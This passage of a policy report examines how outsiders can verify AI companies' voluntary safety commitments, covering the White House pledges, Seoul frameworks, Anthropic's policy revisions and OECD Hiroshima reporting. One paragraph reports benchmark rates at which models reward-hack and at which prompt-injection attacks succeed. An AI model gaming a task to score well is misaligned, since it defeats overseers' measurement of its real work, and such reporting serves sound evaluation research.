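8. Support AI projects on problems like climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

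The July version covered only models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. A company whose models were behind the leaders could have signed it and released new models for years without the commitments applying to them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful overall than the signatory's own best. This covered weaker companies when they improved on their own best models, but a specialised model that was better at biology and weaker overall would fall outside both versions.

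The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and didn't ask for progress reports. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything.

### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, giving 480 scores. They searched documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, with help from the AI search service Perplexity, and ignored leaks and news reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1. Two authors scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. All four authors settled the remaining scores together.

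The fourth commitment illustrates the method. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. Wang and colleagues split this commitment into two indicators, one for starting a new scheme and one for extending an existing one. They wrote criteria for each because the White House had supplied none. A new scheme, for instance, had to cover the flagship model and have public instructions for taking part.

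Microsoft scored 100% because it had launched an AI bounty and a programme for its Copilot assistant. Adobe scored 50% for adding its image generator, Firefly, to an existing bounty. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme against AI-powered cyber threats, but scored zero because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems. The average score was 34%.

Adobe's score of 50% is hard to defend. The commitment offers two options joined by "or", and Adobe took one of them, so on a literal reading it kept the whole promise. If either option earns full marks, eight of the 16 companies pass and the average rises to 50%.

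Scorers also had to judge how much evidence was enough. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce had run two external exercises but didn't get the point, because its documents didn't show how organised the exercises were. Another pair of scorers could reasonably have decided both cases the other way.

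### The scores at the end of 2024

Companies met an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better.

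| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The paper gives two average scores for model-weight security because it treats Palantir in two ways. The headline average is 17%, with 11 companies, including Palantir, scoring zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. No company earned full marks on evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one.

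The company totals count every indicator equally, so public reporting has more than three times the weight of bounties. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but OpenAI stays first. The order near the top is therefore less certain than the large gap between OpenAI and Apple. All of these scores reflect the end of 2024 and don't show what the companies publish now.

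### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment. Adobe, for example, wrote that it red-teamed Firefly internally, but it scored zero on that indicator because it didn't make clear which risks it covered.

A score of zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a measure for some commitments than for others. A company with a bounty will normally advertise it, since a bounty is of little use if nobody knows about it, but a programme to catch employees who steal model weights can work well in secret. Suppose half of all companies have a bounty and half have an insider-threat programme. If 90% of those with a bounty mention it publicly, but only 30% of those with an insider-threat programme do, a company that mentions neither has a 9% chance of having the bounty and a 41% chance of having the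 insider-threat programme.

A positive score is also weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because it relies on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the paper notes that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

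Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a company may not be free to publish what it has told a government. But these reasons apply mostly to details. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-threat programme without giving details that would help someone evade it, and each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

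Short disclosures are hard to score consistently. Microsoft got the point for restricting access to weights after describing access controls on its AI technology in general. Anthropic described access-management tools but did not get the point because it had not specifically mentioned weights. It is hard to see from the reasons given why the two scores differ.

Several commitments made little sense for some of the companies that signed them. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they received full marks for watermarking by default. This raised the average watermarking score to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that did make such models. Default marks also inflated Palantir's total. It met 14 of the 30 indicators (47%), but seven of those were automatic. Without them, it met seven of 23 (30%).

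Even a deserved point doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Salesforce received its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force, and the cited evidence dates from 2019, four years before it signed. Researchers studying Responsible Care could compare members with non-members over many years. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at one date, so their results cannot separate the effect of the commitments from what the companies would have done without them.

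### Newer ratings

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety in general, not on whether they kept a particular set of promises. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. The experts used companies' answers to a survey and public material, including news reports, which Wang and colleagues excluded. In early December 2026 the institute's website still listed the July edition as the latest.

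| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | new | F |

The letters exaggerate some differences because the institute rounds scores down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed its previous grade by 0.02.

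The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Repeated ratings can detect a retreat like this, which a single round of scoring against a fixed text would miss.

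The survey lets companies supply evidence they haven't published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond for the July edition, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and these four hold the bottom four places. We can't tell from the grades alone whether not responding lowered their grades or whether companies with little to show saw no point in answering.

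Mistral objected that the index's framework does not suit its practice of releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection may have some merit, since the three Chinese developers of open models also finished in the bottom half. But all three scored higher than Mistral, so openness is unlikely to fully explain Mistral's low score.

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade even though they criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. The contradiction arises partly because the overall grade averages different things, so good marks for publishing information can offset bad marks for harm. The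 institute also runs its own campaign, and it built the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. Using outside reviewers reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring that. It tests the models themselves on 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the first results.

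One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. A single grade for Google would hide that one of its models had one of the worst results on the first test while another had the best on the second.

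Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it rates, but Nvidia scored poorly, which does not suggest favouritism. The tracker tests finished models, so it cannot show whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised.

### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments. The first is to write precise commitments that state a goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Such wording would have made clear in advance whether Adobe's bounty was enough.

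The researchers also want commitments to fit each company's business or its place in the supply chain. The White House partly did this in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. If the 2023 commitments had taken a similar approach, the researchers would not have had to award points for watermarks on images that a company's models couldn't produce.

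The third recommendation is to make public verification possible, starting with regular reports that match each promise to what the company did. Anthropic already had a web page that did this, and Wang and colleagues praised the format without endorsing its claims. Such reports still need agreed standards of evidence. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing material about its models kept its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has since gone beyond company reports by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

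## The Seoul commitments: checking AI firms against their own safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It gave outsiders a more detailed standard for checking firms than the White House's 2023 list of voluntary commitments, but each firm would write its own standard.

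### What the companies promised

The companies' main promise was to each publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, in France, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025. Under the text of the commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company's framework should set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It should also explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks low enough.

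The company sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has reached one and whether the safeguards are good enough. It should take advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government when it sets the thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the assessments. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, and commercial secrets if releasing them would do more harm than good. They reaffirmed a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

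Two clauses weaken the commitments. The first limits them to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so, like the July 2023 White House commitments, they may not apply to a company that has fallen behind. The second lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. On a literal reading, it applies to every numbered paragraph, including the promise not to deploy.

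### Who published

Nine of the sixteen firms had published a finished framework by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so those two frameworks were not a result of them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists the other six. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

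Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Of the four, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not by December 2025. Nvidia seems to have been a few weeks late. It was missing from an early version of the list that already included xAI's draft, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in March. METR still counted twelve in December, so the signatories that had missed the deadline by more than a few weeks showed little sign of catching up. Since then, pressure to publish has come increasingly from laws in the European Union, California and New York that require some developers to do so.

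Counting published frameworks is a lenient test, since a company can publish one that leaves out most of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the frameworks with the wording of the Seoul commitments and found that most signatories had not met every part. Its examples included Mistral, xAI and Meta, which had published its framework on time. This test is strict, since a company could fail it over something minor.

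### One release under Anthropic's policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July names several capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Anyone can read this threshold, though "significantly help" leaves room for judgement. It is harder to check how Anthropic tests for it, because the policy doesn't specify a test. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a post explaining an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests in biology, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that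 passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

Outsiders can see the test results that Anthropic publishes but have no way to know about any runs it left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a partial remedy in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors could repeat the tests whose results fall closest to a threshold. To do so, they may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which may be too sensitive to share.

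Anthropic says that when in doubt about a threshold, it has applied the safeguards as a precaution. For this threshold, it promises to maintain or improve a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, though trusted customers can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the blocks, and it guards the model's weights against theft. A member of the public can test the classifiers by typing requests, but can't see who has an exemption or how well the weights are protected.

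Anthropic then decides for itself whether to release the model, and outsiders see only the result. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports afterwards, and that the trust must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic has said it will publish a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions, setting out the dangers of its models and whether it believes the benefits justify them. Outsiders can check that each report appears and compare it with the previous one. In some circumstances, Anthropic's policy also requires an external reviewer, who sees a version with few or no redactions.

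One trigger for that review is a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI makes two years of normal progress in one year and automation is plausibly a major reason. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, that would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic holds most of the data needed for either calculation, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a review is due.

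### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", and within days it made the model available to free users. It published no safety results at the time. A model card, Google's version of a system card, followed on 16 April with a short section on safety. A longer report with results on dangerous capabilities came out on 28 April.

That August, 60 UK MPs and peers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They complained that Google had published its safety results late and had not disclosed whether the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had examined the model.

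Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them the institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It said the institute had received the model only after the March release. In April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had explained the missing model card to TechCrunch. She said that Google had already tested the model, that experimental releases were limited and meant to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available.

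The two sides agreed on the dates but not on which event counted as deployment. The model card was 22 days late if Google deployed the model on 25 March, but 62 days early if deployment means general availability, which came on 17 June. The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", and its promise to report a model's capabilities and limitations has no deadline, so it would be hard to prove that Google broke the commitments by publishing late.

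The "experimental" label is still a poor excuse, because Google had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people, and someone planning an attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. A promise tied to the first day anyone outside the company can use a model would have removed the ambiguity.

The parliamentarians' other complaint is stronger. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Its April report mentioned outside testers but did not name them, and Google identified the institute only after a journalist asked. Google could have kept the promise with one sentence, even one saying that no government had tested the model before release.

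Google did not clearly break any commitment by giving the institute the model late. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's own tests therefore mattered most, and the only public evidence that it ran them before 25 March is its own statement.

### xAI's missed date

The draft that xAI published on 10 February 2025 was eight pages long and applied only to models not yet in development, so it didn't cover any that xAI already offered. xAI wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months.

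The three months ran out on 10 May. TechCrunch reported a few days later that xAI had not acknowledged the missed deadline on its official channels. The company released a new model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

Whether xAI also missed the Seoul deadline depends on what counts as publishing a framework. xAI put a document online by the deadline, but the document excluded every existing model. It therefore didn't specify when xAI would withhold any of those models, and specifying this was the main purpose of the commitment.

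The May deadline needs no such interpretation. xAI had set it, and anyone could check whether xAI met it, so the chance of discovery *p* in the incentive condition *c* < *p* × *L* was 1. Either xAI could not finish in time or it expected the loss *L* to be small, as operators do when they leave large satellites in orbit where radar can track them.

### A standard that its author can rewrite

A company can also change a commitment it finds too burdensome. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

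The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will publicly grade itself on these goals, but says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. That could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

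Anthropic's other reasons concern how the old policy had worked in practice. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the biology results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement the safeguards for the most capable models alone. In a report Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

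Anthropic also credits the old policy with some achievements. It says that the need to comply led it to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Outsiders can confirm that those other frameworks exist.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if it could not proceed safely. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and expects the policy to have only some influence on what Anthropic does.

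Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are close behind and pausing is expensive. If the company withdraws the promise as that moment approaches, the people who relied on it get little protection. Outsiders also lose the chance to check whether Anthropic paused when its safeguards fell short, as they could try to do under the old policy. They can now check whether it published its reasons for continuing, which is easier to verify and much easier for Anthropic to do.

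The change probably didn't break the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic announced and explained it, as the clause on changing approaches requires. A critic could reply that this clause was meant to let companies improve how they manage risk, not to let them drop the promise not to deploy. The wording of the text favours Anthropic, although its purpose supports the critic.

Let *R* be the cost to a firm's reputation of openly weakening a promise. A self-interested firm keeps the promise only if the cost of keeping it is lower than both alternatives:

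*c* < *p* × *L* and *c* < *R*

In the earlier example, keeping a promise cost the firm $500 million and being caught breaking it cost $2 billion. If rewriting the promise costs only $200 million, the firm will rewrite it, even if a breach is certain to be discovered. Better verification can't prevent this and may even encourage it, since a firm that can no longer break a promise quietly has more reason to change it.

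Frequent changes also make the reviewer's job harder. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. To check whether Anthropic followed its policy this year, a reviewer has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision. Not every revision weakened the policy; one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over external review.

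Anthropic kept a conditional version of its stricter commitments. It aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which requires some way to know what happens inside its competitors.

### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues argue that independent outside reviews could provide evidence that a company is following its safety framework. Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed, so evidence that rivals are keeping their promises could ease the pressure to release early. Reviews would also help a company's own board, because directors often can't see whether staff follow the framework.

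Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six questions and offer three answers to each:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts from several fields |
| What evidence do they use? | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports, process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
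| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key parties | A public summary, with private details for key parties |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a wider set of key areas complies |
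| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run a compliance review and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also considered consultants, security auditors, specialist AI auditors and law firms. A law firm could often keep its findings confidential under legal privilege, which might make a company more candid with its reviewer.

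The controls in the third row turn a vague promise into yes-or-no questions. If a company promises that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, will stay accurate after release, a reviewer could ask whether two named employees monitor it, whether staff review the threats every quarter and meet after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. This takes more work than grading the original wording, and a rigid list may be slow to adapt to new dangers.

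Reviews also create risks. Someone who learns how a company protects its models could misuse or leak that knowledge. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person who had found a weakness during a cloud security review later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can limit this risk with secure reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens. Reviews also take up managers' time, and some of the cost is fixed, which is harder on smaller developers. A written finding that a company knew about a danger and ignored it could later help prove negligence in court.

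Staff may behave better when they know a review is coming. Reviewing before each release would encourage this when it is most useful, but companies will resist anything that could delay a launch. With annual reviews, a model could be on sale for most of a year before a reviewer discovered that the company had skipped a test.

Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in a first review. The minimalist version would do little for the public, because the company chooses the date, need not publish the result and delays nothing if it fails. Even if the reviewer found a serious breach, the company might face no consequences unless its own board acted.

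In the Gemini dispute, a reviewer with only organisation charts and board minutes probably couldn't establish whether Google's safety tests came before 25 March. A reviewer who could read internal test reports and approval emails might settle it in an afternoon, but would still need a definition of "deploy". Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies decide before the review which actions a failure would delay, and they separately list internal deployment, public deployment, training and the publication of model weights.

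By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews. Neither appears to have published an outside reviewer's findings on whether it followed its framework. Under Anthropic's newer policy, an external reviewer examines the reasoning in a risk report but need not check each promise in the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this review, though it was running pilots.

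The closest thing to a published compliance review is Anthropic's review of itself. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published with the policy's October 2024 version, the company reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and sometimes failed to use standard techniques that might have drawn better performance from its models. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of them from a system card.

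## The G7 Hiroshima code: self-reporting to an international body

Anthropic chose which lapses to look for in its 2024 review, whereas in the Hiroshima AI Process an international body writes the questions that companies answer. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the process to the May 2023 Hiroshima summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. That December the G7's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 voluntary actions include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people identify AI-generated content.

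The G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or in another country that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI. The original questionnaire had 39 questions, on subjects from testing and security to public education about AI.

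The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must report at least every 12 months. But when the OECD launched a new version in May, it only "invited" them to update their reports annually (OECD, 2026).

### Who reports

At the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again. Two American entries with blank names are counted here as Google's, because the 2025 entry has the same date as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

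The membership is certainly wide. It includes RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Leading AI developers have a patchier record:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged, none listed |
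| Mistral | No | Pledged, none listed |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

By late May 2026, 57 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had pledged to report under the new version, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Some may have filed reports that the OECD had not yet posted, since it posted 31 of the year's 35 reports on a single day, 2 October. Amazon's only report was by then 13 months old, past the OECD's limit.

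### Two answers to one question

In the first version, the OECD asked each organisation to describe the tests it uses to decide whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes outside testing of the company's models. Before launching GPT-4o, the company wrote, it gave versions of the model over several months to more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. It also named organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes, and cited work by METR and Apollo Research for o1.

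Anthropic answered with one sentence directing the reader to a section of its own website. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than this.

A reader could ask METR and Apollo to confirm OpenAI's claim that they tested o1. The number of GPT-4o testers and the months they spent are harder to confirm, because OpenAI's supporting link leads to its own system card. GPT-4o was also 11 months old by then, so the answer reveals little about how OpenAI tested the models it was releasing in spring 2025. It also doesn't specify what result would have stopped a release.

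Anthropic's approach is practical because a company with many commitments can keep one page up to date instead of writing the same answer for several governments. But Anthropic has since changed that page, so a reader who wants to know what it claimed in April 2025 needs a saved copy. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, which anyone can check by comparing dates. Outsiders have to trust its statement that all new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

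### What the OECD checks

OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD says they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a one-sentence answer that points to a website passes.

The rules would allow the OECD to request supporting information, which it won't publish, and to remove an organisation that submitted inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But if OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would usually have to discover the problem. The company would then lose its place on a web page that displays participants' names and logos. In the incentive condition *c* < *p* × *L*, the framework by itself adds little to the chance of discovery *p* or the loss *L*.

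### What independent readers found

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found most accounts of companies' practices "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies seldom separated what they were doing from what they planned to do, and seldom gave figures such as error rates to show that their safety measures worked.

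The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might have to compare one company's general policy with another's tests of a single product. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’* (Hersey, 2025) attributes the wide differences between reports partly to the form's lack of structure.

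The OECD's wording was partly to blame for the lack of detail. Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining anything. Yet some of the companies with the most resources and under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones, relying on links to documents they had already chosen to publish.

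Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the form could still help an organisation spot gaps in its policies and settle who was responsible for what. Business customers could learn how a supplier manages risk before signing a contract. Each organisation must also attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, which gives critics a dated statement to compare with any contrary evidence they find later.

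Reporting also costs less than an audit, which helps explain the wide membership, though small firms struggled to find the staff time. Making the reports more useful to outsiders could drive companies away. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to a proposed system for ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. Even without rankings or scores, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the framework had submitted a report.

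### The 2026 revision

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which replaces many of the open questions with checkboxes. It also marks which questions are for companies that train models, build applications or use other firms' systems. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions and giving different kinds of company separate guidance.

Ticked boxes are easier to count but can hide large differences. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a question on testing "both before and after deployment", with "independent third-party red teaming" as one of the boxes. A company could truthfully tick that box whether it hired outsiders once, after a launch, or has them test every model for a month before launch. The OECD also asks, yes or no, whether a national AI safety institute took part. Requiring Google to answer that question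 for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have helped in the dispute over that model.

A new written question from the OECD is more promising. It asks who has authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need, who must sign off and what safeguards must be in place first. A reviewer could check a precise answer against the records of an actual launch. But companies only have to describe their general procedure, so a company could answer well and still skip a step when a competitor was about to release a better model.

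### Promises by Chinese developers

No Chinese company appears on the OECD's list, because China meets none of the conditions for taking part. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed separate safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research.

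Most of this happens inside the companies, as it does with the White House commitments. Outsiders can at least judge whether companies keep the promise of openness, and the results are mixed. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the latest AI Safety Index survey.

The alliance would be poorly placed to inspect its members because it depends on their cooperation, as the American chemical association did with Responsible Care. The Chinese government could demand better evidence, but foreign governments and competitors would learn little unless the government published its findings.

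### What an international inspector would need

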